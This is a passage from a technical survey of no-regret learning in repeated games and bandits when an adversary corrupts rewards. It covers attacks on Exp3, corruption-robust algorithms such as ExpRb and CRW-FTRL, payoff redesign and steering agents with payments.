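In games with poor smoothness constants, a small CCE gap can come with a large loss of welfare. If the two tables of the prisoner's dilemma are exchanged, the true rewards are 0.75, 0.15, 0.65 and 0.05. Cooperation is then dominant, and the only CCE gives the agents 1.5 in total, the best possible outcome. But a reward model with errors of 0.15 can make them observe the original prisoner's dilemma instead. They will then learn to defect and earn a true reward of 0.05 each, or 0.1 in total. The true CCE gap is only 0.1, but the agents have lost 93% of the available welfare. This total matches the smoothness bound. An agent who cooperates is sure of only 0.15, so the game is smooth with λ = 0.2 and μ = 0, and the guarantee is 0.2 × 1.5 minus two regrets of 0.1, which is 0.1.

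## An adversary who alters the reward after seeing the action

Under the all-action count, true regret exceeds observed regret by at most 2C. A strong adversary needs to alter only the reward the agent receives, so it can do the same damage with a much smaller budget. Under bandit feedback, it can make an ordinary no-regret learner play the wrong action in almost every round with a budget that is a vanishing share of T. A learner that knows a bound on the budget can defend itself, even in a game, but it learns more slowly when nobody attacks. From here on, a strong adversary's budget C is the played-action count.

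### Rare actions and large weights

Exp3 divides each observed reward by the probability p of the action played, so changing that reward by c moves the action's estimate by c/p. If the adversary must choose the change before the draw, the action is played only with probability p, and its estimate moves by c on average, as it would with full information. A strong adversary changes the reward after the agent draws the action, so the estimate moves by c/p with certainty.

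Suppose an action has a true reward of 1 and the agent plays it with probability 0.01 in each of 10,000 rounds, or about 100 times in total. If a strong adversary lowers the reward to 0 each time the agent plays the action, it changes rewards by a total of about 100 and reduces the action's total estimated reward by about 100 × 100 = 10,000. A weak adversary would have to lower the reward in all 10,000 rounds to do the same, a total change of 10,000 under the all-action count.

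Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, conclude that the two adversaries differ only in how their corruption is measured. A strong adversary can plan how it would alter each action's reward, then make only the change planned for the action drawn, and only that change counts as corruption. A weak adversary could commit to the same plan before the draw, and the agent would receive the same rewards, but the corruption would be measured by the largest change in the plan.

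In the earlier game, the true reward for cooperating is 0.1 higher than for defecting, whatever the other agent does. An adversary subtracts 0.15 from one agent's reward whenever that agent cooperates, so defection appears better by 0.05. Over a million rounds, the Exp3 regret bound is about 1,665, so the agent cooperates in at most 1,665/0.05 = 33,300 rounds on average. The adversary therefore changes the rewards by a total of at most about 5,000 on average, or 0.005 per round. The agent loses 0.1 in true reward in each of the other 966,700 rounds, so the true CCE gap averages at least about 0.097.

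This does not contradict the inequality for the all-action count, which holds under both descriptions of the attack. If C counts the planned change in every round, it is 150,000 and the observed regret is small. If C counts only the changes made, it is at most about 5,000. But then the observed reward for cooperation equals the true one whenever the agent defects, so the observed regret is about 97,000. Exp3's guarantee does not cover observed rewards that depend on the action drawn in the same round.

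### Why randomising defeats a weak adversary

Research on corrupted bandits started with the weak adversary. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) considers a learner whose actions have fixed reward distributions, such as a platform that chooses which advertisement to show while bots distort some of the clicks. The adversary also sees the current rewards of all actions before it alters any.

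One learner runs several elimination procedures in parallel, from fast ones that tolerate little corruption to slower ones that tolerate more. If the total corruption is C and the learner uses a procedure with probability 1/C in each round, that procedure is exposed to only about one unit of corruption on average and behaves almost as if there were none. The slower procedures can also eliminate actions from the faster ones. The learner does not need to know C, but with K actions its regret can be about KC times the regret without corruption.

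Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, replaced this factor with an added term of order KC, again without requiring knowledge of C. Their algorithm, BARBAR, works in epochs of growing length. It plays apparently poor actions rarely but never drops them, and in each epoch it uses only the estimates from the previous one, so the effect of old corruption fades. In an epoch of N rounds, corruption C shifts an action's average reward by at most about 2C/N, however rarely the learner plays that action. With 100 units of corruption in 10,000 rounds, the shift is at most about 0.02, apart from sampling error. A strong adversary could apply the same 100 units to the 100 rounds in which the learner plays some rare action, shifting its average by 1, the full range of the rewards.

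Both algorithms are protected only if the adversary does not know the draw when it acts. An adversary who sees the draw first can target the rounds in which the learner consults a particular procedure or tries a rare action.

### Low regret makes the attack cheap

The attack on Exp3 in the game above works on any learner with low enough regret. In *Adversarial Bandits with Corruptions*, Yang, Hajiesmaili and colleagues (2020) prove this for a learner that does not know about the adversary and has expected regret of order √T on every two-action problem. For any e between 0 and 1/8, an adversary with a budget of order T^(1/2 + 2e) can raise the learner's regret to order T^(1 − e). Ignoring constants, with a million rounds and e = 0.05, a budget of roughly 4,000 can produce a regret of roughly 500,000.

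The proof uses the learner's regret guarantee to limit how often the adversary must intervene. Let two actions have random rewards with means 1/2 and 1/2 + Δ. Whenever the learner plays the better action, the adversary lowers its reward by 2Δ on average. To the learner, this looks like an ordinary problem in which that action is worse by Δ. Because the learner's regret on such a problem is of order √T, it can play the action only about √T/Δ times. The adversary uses its budget only in those rounds, and the learner loses Δ on average in every other round. Setting Δ = T^(−e) gives a regret of order T^(1 − e) and requires an expected budget of order T^(1/2 + e). The slightly larger budget in the theorem is enough with high probability.

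Yang and colleagues state the result for Exp3 as a corollary, and we can work out its constants from the numbers above. Δ is almost exactly 0.5, so we can take one action that always gives a reward of 1 and another that always gives 0.5. The adversary changes every 1 to a 0. The second action then appears better by 0.5, and Exp3 plays the first at most 1,665/0.5 = 3,330 times on average. The adversary's changes to the rewards therefore total at most 3,330 on average, while the agent's true regret averages at least 498,000.

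In their simulations, Yang and colleagues gave the learner one good action and several poor ones. The adversary set the good action's reward to zero each time the learner chose it, until its budget ran out. Exp3's average performance over 100 runs was much worse once the budget reached about √T.

An attacker can mislead a learner that learns faster with an even smaller total change to the rewards. If rewards come from fixed distributions, the best algorithms have regret of order log T, and *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018) shows that a total change of order log T is then enough to mislead them. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) shows that an attacker can make any no-regret bandit algorithm, however slowly it learns, play a chosen target action in all but a vanishing share of rounds, with a total change that is also a vanishing share of T. The paper also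 proves a matching lower bound on the total change needed by attackers who do not know which algorithm they face.

### ExpRb: compensation for a known budget

Suppose now that the learner knows a bound C on the adversary's budget. The adversary can lower an action's total estimated reward by at most C divided by the lowest probability at which the learner has played that action. Yang and colleagues propose ExpRb, a version of Exp3 that adds roughly this amount back.

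For each action, ExpRb keeps a record q, which starts at 1 and follows the lowest probability at which it has played the action. When it draws the action at a probability p below q, it adds a compensation

δ = min{ C(1 − p/q), 1 }

to the observed reward before dividing by p, and then lowers q to p. If the cap of 1 applies, it lowers q only to (1 − 1/C)q and makes up the difference on later plays. No compensation is due when p is at or above q.

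Without the cap, dividing each compensation by p gives C(1/p − 1/q). Each new q is the previous p, so these terms telescope. As the action's probability falls from 1 to p_min, they add up to C(1/p_min − 1), which covers all but C of the worst the adversary could have done. The compensations themselves add up to much less, at most C ln(1/p_min) for one action, because 1 − x ≤ −ln x. With C = 100 and p_min = 0.01, compensations totaling at most 461 raise the action's total estimate by 9,900.

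Only the smaller number enters the regret bound. In any round, the learner's estimated reward, averaged over its probabilities, is simply the observed reward plus δ. With K actions, the regret of ExpRb is at most of order

√(KT log K) + KC log T.

For two actions, a million rounds and C = 4,000, the explicit bound in the proof is about 64,000, whereas Exp3 can lose 498,000 to such an adversary. Yang and colleagues treat the altered rewards as the ones the learner receives. If the adversary alters only what the learner sees, the regret changes by at most C, so its order stays the same.

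*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) gives a lower bound showing that the factor K in the corruption term is unavoidable. Suppose one of K actions has reward 1, the others have reward 0, and the adversary reports 0 whenever the learner plays the good one. The adversary can do this C times, so the learner has to try every action more than C times to be sure of finding the good one, which wastes on the order of KC rounds. A weak adversary would have to hide the good action in every round, and its budget would run out after C rounds.

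### True rewards that depend on earlier play

The guarantee for ExpRb does not yet extend to games. Yang and colleagues assume that the true rewards are fixed before the first round (the oblivious case), but in a game the true rewards depend on earlier play, including the rounds in which the adversary altered a player's reward. They also bound only the pseudo-regret, and such a bound does not limit the CCE gap of a single run.

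Di and Gu (2026) solve both problems in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*. Each round has three steps.

1. An adaptive adversary sets the true rewards of all actions on the basis of the history. At the same time, the learner sets its probabilities and draws an action.
2. The drawn action produces its true reward, possibly with some noise.
3. A strong adversary sees the action and this reward, and changes the number that the learner will observe.

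This is the order of events in a repeated game with a strong adversary. In the first step, the other players' simultaneous choices determine the true rewards, and these choices may depend on everything that happened before.

Di and Gu study linear bandits, in which each action is a list of d numbers and its reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. The weights are hidden and change from round to round. An ordinary bandit problem with K unrelated actions is the special case in which d is of order K. Against a weak adversary, Liu and colleagues had already achieved regret of order d√T + √d·C up to logarithms, where C is the all-action count. The learner must randomise to achieve this, because a weak adversary can predict a deterministic learner's next action and corrupt only that action's reward. Against a strong adversary, they achieved √(d³T) + dC and left open whether the first term could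 be reduced to d√T.

Di and Gu show that it can. For K actions and a known budget, their algorithm, CRW-FTRL, has regret of order

√(dT log K) + dC

up to logarithmic factors, with high probability in each run. The second term matches a known lower bound. The language models Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 proposed the core of the algorithm and the main proof strategy, while Di and Gu formulated the problem and audited the proofs.

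### How the radii work

CRW-FTRL gives each action a radius, a number that limits how far any single observation can move the estimate for that action. A change of c in the observed reward moves the estimate for action i by at most 3c times i's radius, whichever action the learner draws. Radii never shrink, so an adversary with a budget of C can move the total estimate for action i by at most 3C times its final radius.

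For unrelated actions, each action's radius must be at least 1/p, where p is the action's current probability. Radii never shrink, so once an action's probability has been 0.01, its radius stays at least 100. The radii therefore record how large the amplification can have been, much as q does in ExpRb. The learner uses this record to compensate for the amplification, which the radii do not remove.

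It does so when it chooses its probabilities. In each round, it picks the p that maximises

Σᵢ pᵢSᵢ + Σᵢ rᵢ · [ αpᵢ + (1/η) · pᵢ ln(1/pᵢ) ],

where Sᵢ is action i's total estimated reward so far and rᵢ is its radius. The logarithmic term plays the same role as the entropy in follow-the-regularized-leader, with more weight on actions whose estimates can jump further. The term αrᵢpᵢ acts as a bonus of αrᵢ on the estimate for action i. The learner sets α = 3C + L/η, with L = ln(8KT/δ). The first part of the bonus covers the most that the adversary can have taken from the action, and the second covers bad luck in the draws.

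In the proof, the bonus for the best fixed action exactly cancels the bound on its estimation error. The remaining regret comes from the growth of the bonuses, with each increase weighted by the probability of its action. If a radius stays close to 1/p while p falls, then p times the increase in 1/p adds up to roughly the logarithm of the factor by which p falls, as in ExpRb. Over all actions, the sum is of order d log(dT), and multiplying it by α gives the term dC up to logarithms.

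The algorithm also adjusts the estimates so that their average under the learner's own probabilities equals the observed reward, apart from a small bonus for variance. A corruption of c therefore changes the learner's estimate of its own reward by only c, and the resulting loss is at most C over the whole run.

The algorithm is computationally demanding because each round requires solving a nested optimisation problem, in which the probabilities depend on the radii and the radii on the probabilities. Di and Gu leave open how to solve this problem efficiently with a guarantee.

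### The CCE gap in the true game

We derive the following corollary for games, which Di and Gu do not state. Let n players each run CRW-FTRL. Player i has Kᵢ actions, and a strong adversary alters that player's observed rewards by at most Cᵢ in total. Player i knows Cᵢ and sets the failure probability to δ/n.

From player i's point of view, the true reward of action a in round t is uᵢ(a, oₜ), where oₜ is what the others play. The players draw simultaneously, so oₜ can depend on the past but not on player i's current draw. The true rewards therefore satisfy Di and Gu's assumptions, even if the other players have learned from corrupted rewards themselves. With probability at least 1 − δ, all n regret bounds hold at once. Since the true CCE gap of average play is the largest true regret divided by T, there is a constant c such that

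true CCE gap ≤ c · maxᵢ [ √( Kᵢ · log(KᵢT) · log(nKᵢT/δ) / T ) + KᵢCᵢ · log(KᵢT) / T ].

If every budget grows more slowly than T/log T, the gap goes to zero and average play approaches the set of CCE of the true game. This holds even if the altered rewards do not form a game.

Every player needs the protection because the CCE gap is a maximum over players. In the game where cooperation is always better by 0.1, if one agent runs plain Exp3, the true gap stays near 0.1 under attack even if the other agent uses CRW-FTRL.

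The corollary shows that players can learn a true CCE against a strong adversary, but its constants are too large to give a useful guarantee over realistic horizons. For two actions, a million rounds and δ = 0.01, Di and Gu's explicit bound on one player's regret is about 715,000 + 189C, plus a few thousand for noise. The first term alone allows a gap of 0.71 per round, which is almost no guarantee for rewards between 0 and 1. That gap falls to 0.01 only after nearly 12 billion rounds. The bound is worst-case, and the algorithm may do much better.

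Even when the CCE gap is small, the adversary may also influence which equilibrium the players reach, because a game can have many CCE. For example, two drivers do equally well if both keep left or both keep right, and an adversary might lead them to choose one side by altering a few rewards early on. Neither driver would have any true regret afterwards. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* identifies a related open problem of how to defend against an attacker who wants to promote a particular action, regardless of the learner's regret. An adversary who can alter every player's rewards has even more influence over the outcome.

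### Known and unknown budgets

ExpRb and CRW-FTRL both take C as an input, and they pay for it whether or not anybody attacks. A simpler algorithm from Wang and colleagues shows where the cost comes from. It is designed for fixed reward distributions. The learner plays all remaining actions equally often and drops one only if its average trails the best by more than

2 · [ √( ln(2KT/δ)/N ) + C/N ],

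where N is the number of times it has played each action. The first term allows for chance, and the second allows for an adversary who has spent the whole budget on one action. With C = 100 and a true gap of 0.1 between two actions, the second term alone requires about 2,000 plays of each action before the learner can drop the worse one. It loses about 200 in the process, even if all the rewards were correct.

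A learner cannot avoid this penalty by adapting to the attack it actually meets. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Adversarial Bandits with Corruptions* (2020) asked whether an algorithm that knows about the attacker, but not the budget, could come close to regret of order √T + C. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) later ruled this out by proving that if an algorithm guarantees regret of at most R without corruption, then a budget of order R/d is enough to make its regret linear in T. As in the two-action attack, a learner that has low regret without corruption rarely plays an action that looks bad, so the attacker needs only a small budget to make the best action look bad.

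With a fixed number of actions, a learner that can withstand an unknown budget of order T^0.75 must therefore have regret of about that order even when nobody attacks. Over a million rounds, its regret is about 32,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants.

Wang and colleagues work out the trade-off for K actions with fixed reward distributions. If an algorithm's regret is of order √T without corruption, and corruption adds a separate term, that term must grow at least like C². Their algorithm achieves regret of √(KT) + KC², up to logarithms, using phases that double in length. The learner assumes a smaller corruption budget in later phases, never more than √T/K. If the true budget is larger than assumed, the learner may drop the best action, but it keeps another that is nearly as good.

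The second approach runs about log₂ T copies of an algorithm, each assuming a different budget (2, 4, 8 and so on), and uses another learning algorithm to choose among them. One version has expected regret of order √(KC) · T^(2/3). It learns more slowly when there is little corruption but tolerates larger budgets. The table compares these guarantees for two actions and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

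| Adversary and method | Order of regret | C = 100 | C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, C unknown (Gupta and colleagues) | √(KT) + KC | 1,600 | 3,400 |
| Strong, C known (Wang and colleagues) | √(KT) + KC | 1,600 | 3,400 |
| Strong, C unknown, phases (Wang and colleagues) | √(KT) + KC² | 21,000 | No guarantee |
| Strong, C unknown, choice among copies (Wang and colleagues) | √(KC) · T^(2/3) | 141,000 | 447,000 |

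With 1,000 units of corruption, the term KC² exceeds the number of rounds. But against a weak adversary, not knowing the budget does not change the order of the regret here.

The lower bounds also apply to games, because an opponent may repeat one action, which leaves the agent with fixed rewards. For the upper bounds, there are fewer options in games. He and colleagues run their algorithm with a guess in place of C. The algorithm keeps its guarantee if the true budget is no larger than the guess, but may fail completely if it is larger. The same method works for CRW-FTRL, since C only has to be an upper bound on the budget. With K unrelated actions, a guess of √(T/K) adds a term of order √(KT), which is no larger than the existing learning term. For two actions and a million rounds, this protects the agent against a budget of up to about 700 without changing the order of its regret, but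 any larger guess slows learning.

An agent cannot choose the guess from its rewards alone, because a successful attack looks exactly like an ordinary game in which another action is best. It needs a bound on the attack based on outside information, such as limits on who can alter the reward model's output and how often. Di and Gu leave open what regret is achievable in their setting without such a bound.

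## An outsider who rewrites the payoffs of every agent

An outsider who controls every agent's rewards can alter the payoff table once, before the first round, and leave it in place, whereas a strong adversary waits to see an agent's action before changing the reward. The agents still converge as the folk theorem predicts, but in the altered game. Ma, Wu and Zhu (2021), in *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing*, prove that no-regret agents will then play a joint action of the outsider's choice in all but a vanishing share of rounds, and that the average change to the rewards they actually receive also vanishes.

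### Making cooperation dominant

Ma and colleagues call the outsider a designer and the chosen joint action the target. The designer knows the true payoffs. The agents do not, and each sees only its own reward. Let there be n agents, and let vᵢ be agent i's true reward when everyone plays the target. If k agents play their part of the target in some round, the designer gives agent i

- vᵢ + (1 − k/n)ρ if agent i is one of the k, and
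- vᵢ − (k/n)ρ if it is not.

When everyone plays the target, k equals n and all agents receive their true rewards. An agent that switches to its part of the target raises k by one and gains (1 − 1/n)ρ, whatever the others do. The target action is therefore dominant for every agent. To keep all rewards in range, ρ must be small enough that each vᵢ is at least ρ away from both 0 and 1.

In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose a benevolent designer wants both agents to cooperate. Each agent's true reward for mutual cooperation is 0.6, so ρ can be as large as 0.4. When ρ = 0.4, an agent observes the following rewards.

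| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Agent defects | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Cooperation now earns 0.2 more than defection in both columns. The two rewards also add up to 1.2 for every joint action, because this design always keeps the total constant. The observed game therefore contains no dilemma, and mutual defection looks as good for the pair as mutual cooperation.

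The proof uses only the definition of regret. Cooperation is always the best fixed action in the observed game, and each round of defection adds exactly 0.2 to an agent's regret. An agent whose expected regret is at most R therefore defects in at most R/0.2 = 5R rounds on average. At least one of the two agents defects in every round off target, so at most 10R rounds are off target on average. Over 10,000 rounds, the Exp3 regret bound of 167 allows 1,670 rounds off target, or 16.7%. Over a million rounds, the bound is 1,665 and the share falls to 1.7%. For n agents with the same regret bound, the limit is n²R/((n − 1)ρ) rounds.

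Exp3's guarantee fully covers this case, unlike a strong adversary's attacks, because the designer fixes the payoff table before any agent acts. Average play therefore approaches constant mutual cooperation, which is an exact CCE of the observed game. In the true game, the CCE gap approaches 0.2, as it did when a faulty reward model made both agents cooperate.

In a refinement by Ma and colleagues, the designer changes less, altering a payoff only if the original doesn't already give the target action a large enough lead. The payoffs for mutual defection could then stay at 0.2 each, and cooperation would lead defection by 0.6 when the other agent defects.

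### When constant play is an equilibrium

The gap of 0.2 is an instance of a general fact. If a distribution puts all its weight on one joint action, agent i plays some action a* and the others play o*. Agent i's gain from a fixed deviation to b is then uᵢ(b, o*) − uᵢ(a*, o*). The distribution is a CCE exactly when no agent has a positive gain from any such deviation, which is also the condition for the joint action to be a pure Nash equilibrium. If a designer holds the agents at a joint action that is not a pure Nash equilibrium, the true CCE gap is the largest gain that one agent could make by deviating alone.

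The gap can be the same size whether or not the designer means well. Suppose the target is for one agent to cooperate and the other to defect. Under the true payoffs, the cooperator earns 0 and could earn 0.2 by defecting, while the defector earns 0.8 and cannot gain by switching. The true gap is again 0.2, but one agent now earns nothing.

This target needs a different design because the cooperator's reward of 0 is already at the edge of the range, so no alternative can give less. The designer has to raise the target's own reward for a while. Ma and colleagues mix two tables. One makes the target dominant around some value inside the range, and the other gives the target's true rewards for every joint action. The weight on the dominant table in round t is t^(α + ε − 1), where T^α is the order of the agents' regret and ε is a small positive number. The target action's advantage shrinks to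 zero, but its sum over T rounds grows like T^(α + ε), faster than regret, so the agents still learn to play the target. For agents with regret of order √T, choosing ε = 1/4 keeps both the number of off-target rounds and the total change in received rewards to order T^(3/4). Over a million rounds this is about 32,000, ignoring constants, compared with 1,000 when the target rewards lie inside the range.

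### Two counts of the same corruption

The agents in the cooperation example end up with a true gap of 0.2, although almost every reward they receive is correct. The two counts of corruption explain why this is consistent with the inequality for bounded errors, under which true regret exceeds observed regret by at most 2C.

The change is small by the played-action count. The designer alters an agent's reward by 0.8 when that agent is the only cooperator and by 0.4 whenever it defects. Over a million rounds, each agent defects at most 8,325 times on average, so each agent's count is at most 8,325 × (0.8 + 0.4), or about 10,000. That is at most about 0.01 per round, and this per-round bound falls like 1/√T.

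The all-action count also includes rewards the agent did not receive. While the other agent cooperates, the table lists 0.4 for defection instead of 0.8. This change of 0.4 counts in every round, even if the agent never defects, and adds up to about 400,000 over a million rounds. The inequality for bounded errors uses this count and allows a true gap of 0.8 in the limit, or 0.4 if we use the spread of the errors in place of 2C. The actual gap is 0.2, because always defecting looks 0.2 worse than cooperating in the observed game, and correcting the reward for defection by 0.4 turns that loss into a true gain of 0.2.

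The designer thus controls the agents through a reward they almost never receive.

A small played-action count does limit the true gap if every change raises a reward. All the errors dₜ are then at least zero. The difference between true and observed regret against a fixed action b is Σₜ [ dₜ(aₜ) − dₜ(b) ], and dropping the second term can only increase it. Hence

true regret ≤ observed regret + Σₜ dₜ(aₜ).

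The last term is the played-action count, so an outsider who can only add to rewards cannot create a large true gap without increasing that count.

### Simulations on four games

Ma and colleagues tested their designs on agents running Exp3.P and averaged five trials for each horizon. They chose these targets:

- **Volunteer's dilemma:** all three players volunteer. A player who does not volunteer gains 1 if somebody else does, and everyone loses 10 if nobody does.
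- **Tragedy of the commons:** two farmers each graze 10 sheep on a shared pasture, although the equilibrium is 12 each.
- **Prisoner's dilemma:** both prisoners stay silent.
- **Rock-paper-scissors:** one player always plays rock and the other always plays paper.

The table compares runs of 10,000 and 10 million rounds. The cost is the total change to the rewards all players received, divided by the number of rounds. The gain from deviating follows from the payoffs and is the limiting CCE gap in the true game.

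| Game | True gain from deviating | Rounds on target | Cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's dilemma | 1 | 60% → 98% | 0.98 → 0.05 |
| Tragedy of the commons | 2.8 | 41% → 98% | 9.4 → 0.5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 85% → 99% | 0.71 → 0.03 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 2 | 34% → 88% | 1.7 → 0.40 |

Payoff scales differ between games, with a range of about 58 in the tragedy of the commons but only 2 in rock-paper-scissors. Rock-paper-scissors was the slowest because the losing player's target payoff is the worst possible, so the designer had to use the mixture of tables. The deviation gain is also the largest possible in that game, since the player who keeps losing with rock could have won every round with scissors.

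Two of the targets clearly help the players. Silence halves each prisoner's loss, from 4 to 2, and each farmer's income rises from 29.4 to 31.6. Ma and colleagues also present the volunteer's dilemma as a case for a benevolent designer, but it is less convincing because each player gets 0 when all three volunteer. In a pure equilibrium only one volunteers, and the other two get 1 each.

### The cost of promoting one action

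The same method works on a single learner. In *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, the attacker leaves the target action's reward unchanged and reports the lowest possible reward for every other action. If the target's true reward is always at least ρ, a learner with regret of order T^α chooses other actions at most on the order of T^α/ρ times, and the total change to the rewards has the same order.

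The matching lower bound follows from how slowly Exp3 lowers an action's probability. In the loss-based version, this probability falls on average by at most the learning rate η times the loss the learner receives from the action. If the action's true loss is zero, the attacker must supply all of that loss. With two actions, the probability starts at 1/2, so the attacker must add a total loss of about 1/(2η) to drive it towards zero. An Exp3 learner with η of order T^(−α) still has regret of order T^α, so an attacker who does not know the algorithm must be prepared to make changes totalling order T^α.

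For a million rounds and the usual learning rate of 0.00083, the minimum attack cost is about 600. In the earlier example with true rewards of 1 and 0.5, the cost was at most 3,330, which is within a factor of six of the minimum. The bounds no longer match when the target already has the lowest possible reward. For learners with regret of order √T, the attack cost is then of order T^(3/4), while the lower bound is still √T, and nobody has closed this gap.

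An algorithm that keeps true regret low under attack may still play whatever action the attacker promotes. Suppose one action always earns 0.001 and another always earns 0. A learner that chose the worse action in each of a million rounds would have a regret of 1,000, which is within the usual √T guarantee.

ExpRb compensates for a known corruption budget, but its guarantee applies only if the attacker stays within that budget. In an experiment where the target truly earned 0.5 and the alternative 1, Exp3 played the target in 1.5% of a million rounds without an attack and 98.5% under attack. ExpRb played it in 98.3%, 89.7% and 63.2% of rounds when it assumed budgets of 1,000, about 16,000 and about 251,000. The attacker had no fixed budget and changed rewards by a total of 17,300, 103,000 and 368,000 respectively, each time exceeding what ExpRb had assumed. Although the guarantee did not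 apply, assuming a larger budget still made the attack less effective and increased the total change in rewards it required.

Attackers in this literature lower the rewards of the alternatives so that they don't have to alter rewards in almost every round. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, the first work on such attacks when rewards come from fixed distributions, points out that an attacker could instead raise the target's reward. But if that works, the learner plays the target almost always, and the attacker has to alter its reward each time.

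### Steering with payments alone

Many outsiders can pay agents but cannot fine them. In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) ask how much such an outsider must spend to make a target dominant if it can only promise non-negative payments.

Some promises cost the outsider nothing. In one of their examples, two agents choose between a fast server worth 6 and a slow one worth 4, and each server is worth half as much to an agent that has to share it. The outsider wants agent 1 on the fast server and agent 2 on the slow one. It promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast server, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. The desired choices are now dominant, and when the agents make them, neither payment is due.

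In general, the price of a target is the sum of what each agent could gain by unilaterally deviating from it. The price is zero exactly when the target is a Nash equilibrium. For mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, each agent could gain 0.2, so the price is 0.4 per round. The designer in the earlier table avoided this expense only because it could lower the reward of a lone defector.

The inequality for upward changes extends this conclusion to no-regret agents. If average play approaches constant cooperation, each agent's true regret approaches 0.2 per round while its observed regret vanishes, so the payments to each agent must average at least 0.2 per round. If average payments vanish, so does the true CCE gap. Steering with vanishing payments can therefore select among the equilibria of the true game but cannot lead agents away from them.

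Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, prove that this kind of selection is possible. A mediator wants the agents to play a particular pure Nash equilibrium, and knows the game and a bound R on their regret when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. It pays each agent a small bonus α whenever that agent plays its part, plus 1 if some other agent does not. The payment of 1 makes up for the others' deviations, and the bonus makes the target action better than any alternative by at least α. Over T rounds, agents are therefore off target in at most a constant times R/α rounds, and the average payment is at most α plus a constant times R/(αT). Choosing α of order √(R/T) balances these two terms. If regret is of order √T, both the average payment and the share of rounds off target then fall like T^(−1/4). For two agents running Exp3 over a million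 rounds, the explicit bound on the average payment is about 0.23.

Steering can be much cheaper in a stag hunt. Two hunters earn 1 each if both hunt stag and 0.6 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter 0.7. Both pairs of matching choices are equilibria. A mediator who wants stag can offer 1 to a lone stag hunter, with no bonus. Stag then earns 1 in every case, at least 0.3 more than hare. With the Exp3 bound of 1,665 over a million rounds, each hunter chooses hare at most 5,550 times on average, so the mediator pays each at most 0.0056 per round.

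The total budget must still grow with T, since Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed budget is enough for all no-regret agents. Agents could settle at an undesired equilibrium and leave it only in rounds when the mediator offers enough to break it. If they collect more than half a unit in each of those rounds, they exhaust a budget of B after at most 2B of them, and their regret stays within the allowed limit.

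If the target is a mixed equilibrium, payments alone may not be enough, in which case the mediator must also recommend actions to the agents. In games with several successive moves, if the mediator sees only the moves the agents actually made, no constant cap on individual payments allows steering in every game, but steering works if the cap grows with T.

### When the mediator does not know the payoffs

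A mediator who does not know the agents' payoffs can learn them by offering payments. The mediator could raise the payment for an action until the agent switches to it, but when a no-regret learner switches also depends on payments from much earlier rounds. If its regret against every action is −K, it can play any actions for the next K rounds without violating its no-regret guarantee.

Yorulmaz and Başar avoid the problem by giving the agents context labels and assuming that each agent keeps a separate learner for every label, so a test under a new label starts with no history. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator could pay one agent 2 for cooperating, which keeps it cooperating in almost every round, and offer the other agent x to cooperate. The second agent will mostly cooperate if x is clearly above 0.2 and mostly defect if x is clearly below. The mediator tests two values of x, one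 on each side of the midpoint of its current interval. At least one of them is far enough from the unknown threshold to produce a clear result, so the mediator can narrow the interval and repeat.

Learning all payoff differences to accuracy e takes on the order of Mn³/e² rounds, where M is the number of joint actions. For two agents with two actions each, this is 32/e², ignoring constants. Under the same assumption on contexts, the comparable bound from earlier work is about 33,000/e².

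The full algorithm learns the payoffs, computes the best equilibrium and steers towards it at the same time. In a run of T rounds, it uses about T^(3/4) for learning, or 32,000 out of a million. The equilibrium is an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, a version of correlated equilibrium for games with successive moves in which agents receive each recommendation only when they reach the decision it applies to. With high probability, the distance between actual and recommended play and the mediator's shortfall from its best equilibrium value both fall like T^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors. Average payments fall more slowly, like T^(−1/8). Over a million rounds, T^(−1/8) is still 0.18, and the mediator of a two-agent game must be able to offer as much as 90 in a single round to an agent whose true payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

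In 20 simulated runs of the stag hunt above, the agents followed recommendations after the first few updates, but the recommendations improved more slowly. In Kuhn poker, a small card game, all three measures fell over 50,000 steering rounds. The assumption about contexts is the main limitation. An agent that runs one copy of Exp3 and ignores the labels violates it, and Yorulmaz and Başar leave weaker assumptions to future work.

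Permanent payments are sometimes worth making. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies a mediator that maximises its own utility minus its payments. The paper characterises the best long-run average the mediator can achieve and gives an algorithm that comes within order T^(−1/4) of it without knowing the agents' payoffs in advance. Suppose the mediator in the prisoner's dilemma values the agents' total true reward. Cooperation raises that total from 0.4 to 1.2 per round and requires payments of 0.4, so the mediator gains 0.4 per round after payments.

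Information can reduce steering time, but it does not remove the need for payments. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) studies two investors who do not know whether conditions are good or bad and a mediator who does. It shows that for some targets, signals are not enough even combined with vanishing average payments. A signalling phase before the game can still give the agents a better starting point. Raising the initial probability of the right action from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the paper's bound on the share of rounds off target by about 28%, at a failure probability of 5%.

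### A failure of convergence or a use of it

Judged by the true rewards, the agents in the redesigned prisoner's dilemma fail to converge to a CCE. Each could earn 0.2 more per round by always defecting, and a no-regret learner is supposed to find such an improvement. The agents miss it because the designer has misrepresented the rewards for defection. They have little chance of noticing, since the rewards for mutual cooperation are correct. The designer could use the same method to hold one agent at a reward of 0, with the same true CCE gap. On this reading, the agents are lucky to end up cooperating, because the learning process no longer protects their interests.

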